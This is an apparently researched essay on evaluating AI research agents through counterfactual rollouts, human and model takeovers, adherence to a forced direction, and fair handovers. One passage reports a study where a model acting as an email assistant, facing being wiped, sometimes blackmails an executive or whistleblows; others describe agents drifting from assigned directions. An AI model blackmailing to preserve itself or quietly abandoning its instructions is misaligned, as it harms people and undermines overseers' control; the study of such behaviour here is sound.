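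Then 58 reviewers, who did not know where the ideas came from, read the papers and code and rated the projects on scales from 1 to 10. Each project received four or five reviews. The reviewers rated faithfulness to the original idea at 6.5 for human ideas and 6.4 for AI ideas, and they gave the code the same average rating in both groups. Careless execution of the AI ideas is therefore unlikely to explain the results below.

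| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost between 1.0 and 1.8 points more than the human ideas, a statistically significant difference on all four measures. Their final scores were also lower, but none of those differences is significant when each project counts once. Three of the four become significant if each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but several reviews of one project are not independent evidence about the idea.

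Some AI ideas proposed more than the participants could carry out. In six of them, participants replaced evaluations by human raters, such as native speakers of several languages, with automatic scoring to save time and money. The AI ideas still lost significantly more after the researchers excluded these six.

Reviewers' new information seems to be a larger part of the explanation. Before execution, they often assumed that the experiments would succeed. Afterwards, they could see weak results, missing comparisons and high computing costs. They also paid more attention to experimental design, but they did so for both groups of ideas, so stricter reviewing alone would not explain why the AI ideas lost more.

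### What one execution per idea can show

The correlation between an idea's overall scores before and after execution was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. There were only 24 AI ideas, so the first figure is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.48 to 0.32. The early scores may have had some predictive value, but probably not much.

*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) found a similar weakness in judgments based on text. Li and Chen compared 26 ideas that researchers had carried out with untested rewrites of the same ideas. A judge who read only the final text preferred the rewrite in ten cases, and letting the judge look up related papers did not prevent this. So experts' agreement about an untested proposal is weak evidence that it would work.

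In the experiment by Si and colleagues, each idea was a separate project. No two branches started from the same state, so the experiment is not a set of counterfactual rollouts. Random assignment lets us compare how well AI and human ideas do on average when researchers like these carry them out, but it cannot give a decision score for any particular pair of ideas.

Each idea was carried out only once, so a low score could reflect a bad idea or a researcher who struggled with it. For the same reason, the experiment does not show how much results vary between researchers working on the same idea. The results also concern prompting techniques proposed by a 2024 model, and may not hold for newer models or for projects that involve training.

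A true rollout would restore one project and randomly assign several researchers to each direction.

### When the research community carries on

Comparing a model's ideas with later publications is a looser form of human continuation. The starting state is the literature up to some date, and everyone in the field carries on from there.

*IdeaTaste* measured the models' proposals against 11,566 papers from January to August 2026 in four areas of AI research. A language-model judge compared five parts of each idea: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. A part of a human paper counts as covered if at least one of the five most similar proposals shares it. Parts that papers rarely share, such as the research plan, carry more weight.

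Even human papers rarely match one another by this standard. When the researchers compared the 2026 papers with each other, coverage was 10.5 to 13.9 percent, depending on the area. The models' proposals averaged 18 percent of that human level on ideas and 26 percent on a separate measure of which papers they cited. Generating up to 17 times as many proposals did not bring the models up to the human level.

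However, a close match did not indicate quality. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, matched the most human ideas, but expert reviewers gave its proposals an average overall rating of 22.5 out of 100, while the other five models averaged between 35.6 and 46.9. Perhaps vague proposals match more papers because they rule out less.

Tian, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *ForeSci*, test research decisions more directly. Their 500 tasks cover four kinds of decision:

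- predicting which direction will gain momentum
- finding the main bottleneck in a field and what removing it would make possible
- ranking options for a research team
- choosing a suitable conference or journal for a project

Models can use only literature from before a cutoff date, in most tasks 30 September 2025. The correct answers come from later papers.

Four language models without access to the literature scored between 0.59 and 0.63 for agreement with these answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Research agents built on the same models scored between 0.62 and 0.66. On average, the agents improved more at arguing for a direction than at choosing one. They gained about 0.02 in agreement and 0.05 in persuasiveness, which was estimated by a program trained on human ratings.

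One agent ranked the evaluation of embodied AI (systems that act in a physical or simulated world) last because the tools were immature. The reference answer ranked it first because the lack of good evaluation was the most important bottleneck. The agent's reason might have been sound for a single team with a short deadline. A research community can build the missing tools, so it may succeed in directions where most of its teams would fail.

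### Directions nobody pursued

Scores based on publications can strongly favour popular directions. Suppose ten directions are equally good and researchers pursue three of them. An agent that picks one at random always makes a good choice, but it scores only 30 percent on average. A fruitless direction can count as correct if enough people publish on it. Because researchers often leave failed attempts unpublished, a direction that several groups tried and abandoned can look like one that nobody considered.

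Tian and colleagues reduce the problem by accepting an average of 4.4 neighbouring directions as answers in their tasks on predicting directions. This helps an agent whose choice is close to what researchers did, but not one whose choice is good but unpopular.

Measuring a paper's influence has the same limitation, because a project that nobody carried out has no citations. In *TastyBench*, models predict which papers will gain citations faster, though its developers suspect that citations are a flawed measure of research taste.

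*IdeaTaste* checked whether proposals without a match were overlooked opportunities. Eleven reviewers assessed 96 proposals and 96 papers from 2026 without being told which was which. Half of each group had a match in the other group. The table shows how likely the reviewers thought the ideas were to succeed, from 0 to 100.

| Documents | Papers from 2026 | AI proposals | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a match | 69.0 | 54.2 | 14.8 |
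| Without a match | 72.4 | 46.6 | 25.8 |

The researchers conclude that the proposals without a match were mostly weaker directions. But about a third of the increase in the gap comes from higher ratings for the unmatched papers, and the proposals' overall ratings were about 11 points lower than the papers' in both rows. More importantly, the reviewers were predicting success, and the experiment by Si and colleagues gives little reason to trust such predictions.

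The comparison also favours the papers because their writers had run the experiments and could revise the idea before publication, whereas the proposals were first attempts. Li and Chen point out that the idea in a published paper is rarely the one the project began with. To find out whether any unmatched proposals are good directions, people would have to carry out a random sample of them, along with a sample of the matched ones.

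### Human hours as a score

An evaluator can also let the agent work until its budget runs out and then measure how much human work remains. If H(s, d) is the expected human hours needed to bring the result of direction d up to an agreed standard, the advantage of d over d′ is H(s, d′) − H(s, d), the expected hours saved.

This score can give credit for work that is nearly finished. Suppose the standard on PFDelta is a 40 percent cut in the loss. One agent tunes the recipe and cuts the loss by 5 percent. Another writes a new training objective but makes a sign error and gets no valid result. Tuning scores better on the final loss. But a researcher might need two hours to fix the sign error and check the new result, and twenty hours to write a new objective for the tuned network. Measured by remaining work, the new objective is 18 hours better.

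METR, an evaluation organisation, has made rough estimates of this kind for software. In its *Research Update* (2025), an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on 18 real issues from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the original developers' tests 38 percent of the time. METR reviewed 15 of its patches (proposed code changes) by hand, and none was ready to use. They lacked tests or documentation, for example, or did not follow the project's formatting rules.

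METR estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to fix each patch, but only 26 minutes for the four that had passed the tests. This implies about 48 minutes for the 11 that had failed. The original developers took an average of 1.3 hours on the full set of issues, so even a failed patch may have left less work than starting again. METR describes its estimates as very rough, because it compared the patches with the finished human versions and nobody made the repairs.

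In a larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the automatic tests, even after an adjustment for inconsistent reviewing. They accepted only 68 percent of the human patches that the same projects had adopted, which shows how noisy a yes-or-no decision can be.

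The maintainers also estimated each patch's progress towards being acceptable, and the human patches averaged about 90 percent. METR warns that the agents had no chance to respond to feedback, which human developers normally do. In practice, a short comment to the agent might replace much of the human repair work.

Newer models still leave work for people. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six recent models, given tasks from the research group Epoch AI's real work, met the group's standard for its own employees.

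People who carry on from an agent's work have to check it as well as repair it. In *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026), an agent drafted a mathematical development detailed enough for a computer to check. This cost $70 and took two hours of computing and one day of human review, compared with about five days for a human version. The agent's version saved about four days of human work, but the two were not of equal quality, because the agent's document was less clear and not ready for publication.

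*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) offers a simple model of this effort. For novel work that no program can check, human time is proportional to (ν + c)E, where E is the size of the task, ν is the share that is new and needs human direction, and c is the human time needed to check each unit of work. If a project would take 100 hours, 30 percent of it is new, and each hour of work takes a tenth of an hour to check, people still have to spend about 40 hours. These made-up numbers illustrate why a direction that is hard to check can require many human hours even if the agent makes no mistakes.

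The count should include everyone's time, because an agent's user could report a large time saving while a colleague does the checking. In a survey for *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), 55 percent of 299 respondents said they had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, which took an average of 1.6 hours a week.

A long repair time can reflect the skill of the person making the repairs rather than poor work. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) found that people who wrote better cover letters before they had AI help spent longer editing AI drafts. Skilled people may notice more problems or set a higher standard. An evaluator therefore needs a fixed standard for when the work is finished and a separate reviewer to confirm that both branches have met it.

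### Cost, skill and motivation

Si and colleagues paid participants $20 an hour plus $600 for completing the project. Projects took 103 hours on average, so each cost about $2,660 and all 43 cost about $114,000, before reviews and computing. At the same rates, the 32 runs needed to detect a difference of one standard deviation between two directions would take about 3,300 hours and cost about $85,000. At TasteVal's average cost for an expert run, they would cost about $292,000. If each run takes up to three months, a newer agent may also have replaced the one that made the decision.

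Differences in skill are one reason so many runs are needed. In a small industrial trial, *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), two developers working without AI finished the same task in 18 and 33 minutes, and a third ran out of time with an agent's help. If a different one of these developers had continued each branch, the difference in skill could easily have hidden the difference between directions. Random assignment prevents a consistent bias, but it doesn't remove this variation.

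An evaluator can restore an agent to its earlier state, but a person remembers the first branch while working on the second, so each person should complete only one branch of a given decision. To compare people with themselves, the evaluator could give everyone several unrelated decisions and randomly assign which branch they follow in each.

People also work harder on projects they believe in. Participants in the experiment by Si and colleagues spent 17 percent less time on AI ideas than on human ones. They may have found the AI ideas less interesting, but they were also somewhat more familiar with the topics of the AI ideas, which may have needed less work. Participants could publish their projects afterwards, which gave them another reason to work hard on promising ideas.

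Of the 66 people who started, 23 did not finish. Only one left because of the idea, and the others gave personal reasons. If people abandon one direction more often than another, averaging only the finished projects makes that direction look better than it is. The evaluator should report dropouts for each branch and decide in advance how to count them.

### Hiding the source of a choice

People who carry on need to know which direction to follow, but not who chose it. Both branches start from the same files, so the evaluator can describe the two directions in the same style and leave out which one the agent preferred. The project's records may still reveal the preference, for example if the agent wrote in its notes that it expected tuning to fail. Removing that passage hides the preference but also changes the state slightly, so the evaluator should remove it from both branches.

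Hiding the source from reviewers is harder when a model has written the text. In the *IdeaTaste* review, the experts labelled 86 percent of the AI proposals as AI-generated, but also 39 percent of the human papers, so they could tell the source only some of the time. A dislike of AI writing could have lowered the AI proposals' ratings, but it would not easily explain why unmatched proposals did worse than matched ones, because reviewers labelled both groups as AI-generated equally often.

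Si and colleagues had a better safeguard. Human participants wrote the final papers in both groups, so the reviewers did not have to judge a model's prose. In METR's review of patches, the maintainers did not know who had written the code, but they may have recognised human patches that their projects had already adopted. On a task like PFDelta, a program can grade the final network, so knowing who made the choice could influence only the people carrying on.

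## Does whoever carries on keep to the chosen branch?

A counterfactual rollout forces one choice and leaves all later ones free, so whoever carries on can undo the forced choice. An agent told to build a new training objective on PFDelta might return to tuning after the first crash, simplify the objective until little of it is left, or misunderstand the instruction and build something else. The result still counts towards the new objective, even though the run mostly tested another direction. Adherence is how closely whoever carries on keeps to the forced choice.

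### How straying changes the score

In the A/B example, an agent that completes 80 percent of its steps gets 0.80 from A and 0.32 from B. Suppose an evaluator forces this agent into B, but the agent returns to A half the time and still gets 0.80 when it does. B's recorded value is then 0.56, and the gap between A and B halves from 0.48 to 0.24. If the results vary as much as before, detecting the smaller gap takes four times as many runs.

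The agent in this example strays at random, but a real agent is more likely to leave a direction that is going badly. Suppose it works on B until a step fails and then switches to A, again without penalty. It finishes B 10.7 percent of the time and otherwise gets A's 0.80, so B's recorded value is 1.04. That is 0.24 higher than A's value, although B would score 0.48 lower than A if the agent always kept to it. Starting with B and falling back on A is a better plan than A alone, but the score no longer measures the value of B itself.

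Research agents do stray in this way. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), which covers four attempts at autonomous research, describes "implementation drift", in which agents that hit technical trouble move towards simpler, more familiar methods. In one project, an agent had to combine a learned model of an environment with a particular planning method. Time limits stopped training at 1 percent of the planned steps, and the agent began simplifying the script. Kirgis and colleagues found that agents lost track of instructions after the harness compressed a long conversation. But those agents also struggled to abandon failing approaches, so keeping closely to the chosen branch is not always a sign of good research.

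Reinterpretation is harder to notice because the code still runs. *IdeaAMBIG* (2026) warns that when a description omits a choice that defines the method, an agent may fill the gap with its own assumption and write working code for a different method.

### Assigned and followed effects

Clinical trials have the same problem, because patients do not always take the treatment they are assigned. An intention-to-treat analysis compares patients by the treatment they were assigned, whatever they took. The per-protocol effect is the difference in outcomes there would be if everyone followed their assigned treatment. For research decisions, intention-to-treat corresponds to the effect of being assigned a direction, and per-protocol to the effect of following it.

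A laboratory needs the assigned effect if it wants to know what will happen when it tells its agent to build a new objective, because the agent will also stray from that instruction in ordinary use. Showing that the new objective is the better research idea, or that one agent picks better directions than another, requires the followed effect. Training an agent on its own rollouts requires the assigned effect, but the agent may keep to directions it picks itself more often than to ones an evaluator imposes.

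Estimating the followed effect by discarding the runs that strayed can bias the result. Ferreira and Tanni (2026), in *Why intention-to-treat matters*, illustrate this with a trial of two kinds of breathing support, in which 117 of 1,766 patients switched to the other treatment. Many probably switched because they were getting worse, so excluding them would leave a healthier group and make the original treatment look better than it is. In the A/B example, if the agent leaves B after any failed step, discarding the runs that strayed means discarding the failures, which raises B's value from 0.32 to 3.

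A trial of heart drugs in the 1960s and 1970s shows that adherence can predict good results even when the treatment does nothing. Men who took at least 80 percent of their placebo pills had five-year mortality 10.9 percentage points lower than men who took fewer. Murray and Hernán (2018), in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, adjusted for the men's health before and during the trial. The remaining differences in mortality were between −0.7 and 4.5 points, with wide margins of error.

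Evaluators could make similar adjustments, because an agent's logs record the errors and interim results from before it changed direction. But a decision score may rest on eight runs, far fewer than the 2,787 men in the trial's placebo group. Cole, Edwards and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reducing Bias in Estimates of Per Protocol Treatment Effects* that, without adjustment, discarding cases that deviate is valid only if the deviations are completely random within each group.

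Another method is to keep every run and estimate the effect on those who would follow their assignment. *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* (Dodd, White and Williamson, 2017) describes its use in a vitamin A trial in 450 Indonesian villages. The distribution system failed to reach 20 percent of the children assigned to the vitamin. Assignment reduced infant mortality by about 40 percent, but the estimated reduction among children who would receive the vitamin if assigned to it was more than 70 percent.

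For a decision score, the equivalent is to divide the assigned score by the share of B runs that stay in B. This assumes that every A run stays in A, and that a run that leaves B does as well as it would have done in A. When half the runs leave B at random, this gives −0.24 / 0.5 = −0.48, which is correct. When runs leave B only after a failure, it gives 0.24 / 0.107, or about 2.2, which is B's advantage in the runs where B happens to succeed rather than the overall effect of following B.

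In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) applied an intention-to-treat comparison to automated research. They fixed the written description of each idea, had agents write independent programs for it, and tested whether a program selected for its high score would beat a fresh implementation of the same idea. Across 31 classification tasks, the selected programs led by 0.38 points with one coding method and by 0.45 with another that gave agents more freedom. With any one task left out, these leads were still at least 0.20 and 0.14, respectively. When the researchers accounted for fidelity to the idea, the second lead was 0.33, but it fell to 0.01 without one particular task.

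### Inserting a choice the agent would not have made

One way to force a direction is to write it into the agent's record as though the agent had chosen it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested such edits on the reasoning that models write before they act. In the main scenario, a model works as a company's email assistant and learns that an executive plans to wipe it and is having an affair. Models sometimes blackmail the executive. A second scenario concerns whistleblowing.

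The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage the model, such as an expression of doubt or an ethical concern. Some were handwritten, some came from another model, and some came from a different run of the same model. For a fourth type, the model regenerated its next sentence many times from the same point, and the researchers kept a version with the intended meaning. The table gives the share of insertions that had no effect on the reasoning around them.

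| Source of the sentence | Blackmail scenario | Whistleblowing scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Another model | 26.1% | 25.7% |
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 14.0% |
| Same model, different run | 27.6% | 17.8% |
| Regenerated at the same point | 11.4% | 7.1% |

The first three types also had little effect on the model's final decision, while some kinds of regenerated sentence eliminated blackmail or whistleblowing. These were short scenarios with open models from 2025, so the percentages do not carry over to research agents. The results still suggest that an agent may ignore an inserted choice that doesn't fit its earlier reasoning, which would lead the evaluator to wrongly conclude that the choice makes no difference.

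If the agent sometimes picks the direction on its own, the evaluator can regenerate just the decision until it does. An agent that picks the new objective 2 percent of the time would need about 50 attempts on average, but each takes only a few model calls. The evaluator should get the decision to tune by the same method, so that both branches begin with a reason in the agent's own words. Regenerating does not work if the agent would never pick the direction. In that case, an open instruction is probably safer than a forged decision, because models are trained to follow instructions.

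Removing an idea can be as hard as inserting one. When Macar and colleagues deleted a sentence and let the model continue, the same idea often came back. They therefore kept regenerating the text and counted the rounds until the idea stopped recurring. Statements about the model's own survival disappeared after about one to four rounds, while plans were harder to remove.

After a single deletion, all types of sentence appeared about equally important. When the researchers looked only at continuations in which the deleted idea never returned, planning sentences had the clearest effect on the decision and statements about survival had almost none.

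In a PFDelta rollout, an agent forced to tune might likewise invent the new objective six hours later. That is acceptable if the evaluator wants to know whether it matters which direction comes first. If the evaluator wants to know how much the new objective helps, the switch contaminates the comparison, as when patients in a control group obtain the treatment. Keeping only the tuning runs where the agent never switched could bring back the selection bias, since an agent may have stuck with tuning because it was going well. It is better to prevent the switch, for example by locking the file that defines the objective in every tuning run.

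### Can one model build on another's work?

A different agent that takes over may accept the direction but fail to use the work it inherits. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, tested 15 open models with up to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and coding problems. In the first test, they interrupted a model's reasoning on a problem it could solve and inserted part of its reasoning about a different problem. On mathematics problems that all the models could normally solve, the models recovered 74.9 percent of the time on average.

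Models with better ordinary mathematics scores were not reliably better at recovering. AM-Thinking-32B had the highest score, 82.6 percent, but recovered only 33.4 percent of the time, while Qwen3-1.7B scored 59.9 percent and recovered 98.4 percent of the time. Interruptions at the start reduced recovery the most. Keeping the model's opening paragraph, which usually restates the problem, raised average recovery above 83.5 percent for all but two models.

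The second test used problems that a model had solved at most once in eight attempts. Li and Goyal gave that model the first 20 to 80 percent of a stronger model's reasoning. On the mathematics problems shared by all ten models in this test, no model succeeded more than 9.2 percent of the time. Success rates were higher on problem sets chosen separately for each model, but about 19 percent of the excerpts in those sets already contained the answer. The ten models are small and old, and the stronger model's text was inserted into the models' reasoning without the label that a proper handover would include.

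Inherited text also affects larger models. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) had nine models write the last reply in conversations that other models had begun. In an instruction-following test, the switch changed success rates by −8 to +13 percentage points. In another test, where models answered questions about a passage they could still see, they sometimes stayed consistent with the earlier model's answers instead of checking the passage.

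Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) studied longer handovers in *The Handoff Tax*, using 58,000 runs on real software issues. One model began the work and another from the same company finished it. The second model always received the edited files, along with the full record of the first model's work, a summary or no record. The table gives the percentage of issues solved. Each row covers only the issues still in progress at the switch, so the results for a model working alone differ between rows.

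| First model → second model | Weaker model alone | Stronger model alone | Full record | First model's summary | Files only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 → Opus 4.7 | 60.7 | 79.2 | 69.2 | 71.8 | 72.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna → Sol | 58.7 | 83.7 | 67.5 | 68.8 | 79.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 → Haiku 4.5 | 54.6 | 75.8 | 65.6 | 66.8 | 60.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol → Luna | 63.6 | 85.8 | 81.0 | 79.8 | 75.4 |

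The stronger models did best when they received the weaker model's files without its record. They still solved fewer issues than when they started afresh, so the inherited edits also reduced their success. The weaker models, by contrast, did worst without the stronger model's record.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *AgentBaton*, which paired Qwen3.8-27B with three stronger models on long software tasks. When Kimi K3 took over from Qwen at the 30 percent mark, it solved 62.0 percent of tasks if the record was in a separate file it could consult, but 47.8 percent if the record was in its own conversation. When Qwen took over from Kimi, it did better with the record in its conversation, solving 69.9 percent of tasks rather than 56.6 percent. Results were mixed when GPT-5.6 Sol handed over to Qwen, possibly because Sol's full reasoning is hidden.

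If a stronger reference agent takes over completely, the rollout therefore measures how well that agent performs after a handover, which may be well below its usual level. This loss cancels in the decision score if it is equal in both branches. The loss may differ if the project has already spent ten hours on tuning, because the notes from that work would help the agent in the branch that continues tuning and could lead it to drift back to tuning in the other.

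It is unclear how large this loss would be in research. When Ganz and colleagues repeated the handover on questions that require extensive web searching, GPT-5.6 Sol took over with the full record and recovered 95.8 percent of its advantage over the weaker model. Research involves both editing code and gathering evidence, so neither result is enough to estimate the loss.

### Lack of context or lack of skill

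A failed takeover may mean that the new agent could not do the work, or only that it received too little information. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) separated these explanations by varying only the notes. They interrupted Qwen3.6-27B at 181 points in 75 software tasks, then had a successor continue from the same files. The successor received either no notes, the full event log, a written summary, or structured notes with fixed headings.

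When another copy of Qwen took over, it had the same skill as its predecessor, so any benefit had to come from context. It solved 46.4 percent of the tasks without notes and 52.5 percent with the full log. The median number of recorded actions and tool responses fell from 99 to 41. Devstral, a different model, improved from 34.3 to 49.2 percent. Across all three successors and all types of notes, this measure of effort fell by 20 to 59 percent.

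Even with the best notes, successors completed at most 28.2 percent of the tasks at the 110 points where the work was unfinished, compared with 13.6 to 23.6 percent without notes. The remaining failures are presumably due to the difficulty of the tasks and the limits of the models.

*AgentBaton* describes a case in which Qwen failed for lack of skill. The task was to fit peaks in data from Raman spectroscopy, which identifies materials by how they scatter light. When Qwen took over at the 30 percent point, it failed because it fitted the peaks in the wrong coordinate system. By the 45 percent point, GPT-5.6 Sol had worked out and checked the correct conversion, and Qwen succeeded when it took over from there. The first handover had left out nothing that GPT-5.6 Sol knew, because GPT-5.6 Sol had not yet solved that part of the problem.

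When a branch fails, an evaluator can try both fuller notes and a stronger agent for the next piece of work. If the branch succeeds with fuller notes, the original agent lacked context. If it still fails, but the original agent succeeds after the stronger agent has done the next piece of work, the original agent probably lacked skill. The second test changes the continuation policy, so its result explains the original score but should not replace it.

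### What a fair handover needs

Every branch has to start from exactly the same state, as Li and colleagues assume in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*. Copying the files is not enough if a program was running at the time. *AgentBaton* rebuilds the state by replaying the recorded actions, but in a research project this could mean rerunning hours of training, with slightly different results each time.

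*Shepherd* (Yu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that saves the agent and its environment together. It records each model call, tool call and file change in a Git-like history. To create a branch, it captures the files, running processes and the agent's settings in a single step. It stores the data that branches have in common only once and saves later changes separately. Returning to an earlier point restores a byte-for-byte copy.

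Creating a branch took 134 to 143 milliseconds, whether the software environment was 42 megabytes or 5.8 gigabytes. Fully copying the largest environment took 53 seconds. These timings come from terminal tasks, so they do not show how well the method would work with a training job spread over several GPUs. An evaluator can avoid branching a running job by placing the decision point just after the job has finished and saved its results.

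Some actions cannot be undone. Shepherd can reverse changes to files, and to databases if the user supplies a procedure, but it can only record an email or a model call. If a PFDelta agent has already used one of three permitted submissions to an outside test server, returning to a snapshot will not restore that submission, so the evaluator has to give every branch its own simulated server with two submissions left.

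The notes should also be the same in every branch, and their author should write them before learning which direction will be forced. KC and Budathoki's structured notes list the changed files, the latest test, what remains uncertain and how to verify the work. They describe the notes to the successor as historical evidence and instruct it to check the project before relying on them. Li and Goyal's finding about opening paragraphs is a reason to restate the task as well. Since the best format depends on who takes over, the evaluator should try several on other projects and then use one for both branches.

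The instruction that forces the direction needs equally neutral wording. Agents would follow the direction to different degrees if told to "build a new training objective" or to "try a new objective if you think it is feasible". The executor prompt in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* is a useful model because it both fixes the direction and tells the agent that if a good-faith attempt gives poor results, it should report them as the finding. An agent allowed to report failure has less reason to replace the idea with something that works.

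Both branches also need equally detailed plans. Hirzel and Jabbarvand (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analysed 21,120 runs by coding agents and found that the agents did worse with a poor plan than with none. Regular reminders of the plan reduced violations and improved results, so an evaluator can use them to raise adherence, provided both branches get them equally often.

If the agent may change course, the evaluator should set the conditions beforehand. For example, if the forced direction includes a plan to return to tuning when training is still unstable after four hours, an agent that does so has kept to that direction. Similarly, Dodd and colleagues describe a trial of blood-pressure drugs that compared policies of starting with one drug and then making whatever changes became necessary.

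Finally, someone has to check what each run did. For PFDelta, the rule might require the power-balance loss to have a weight above zero in the training objective for at least 80 percent of the remaining GPU time. The checker should read the code and logs as well as the agent's own report, and should not see the final grade. Ferreira and Tanni recommend reporting the intention-to-treat result as the main analysis, with the per-protocol result alongside it. The evaluator can likewise report the score from all runs first, then the share of runs in each branch that adhered and why the others left.
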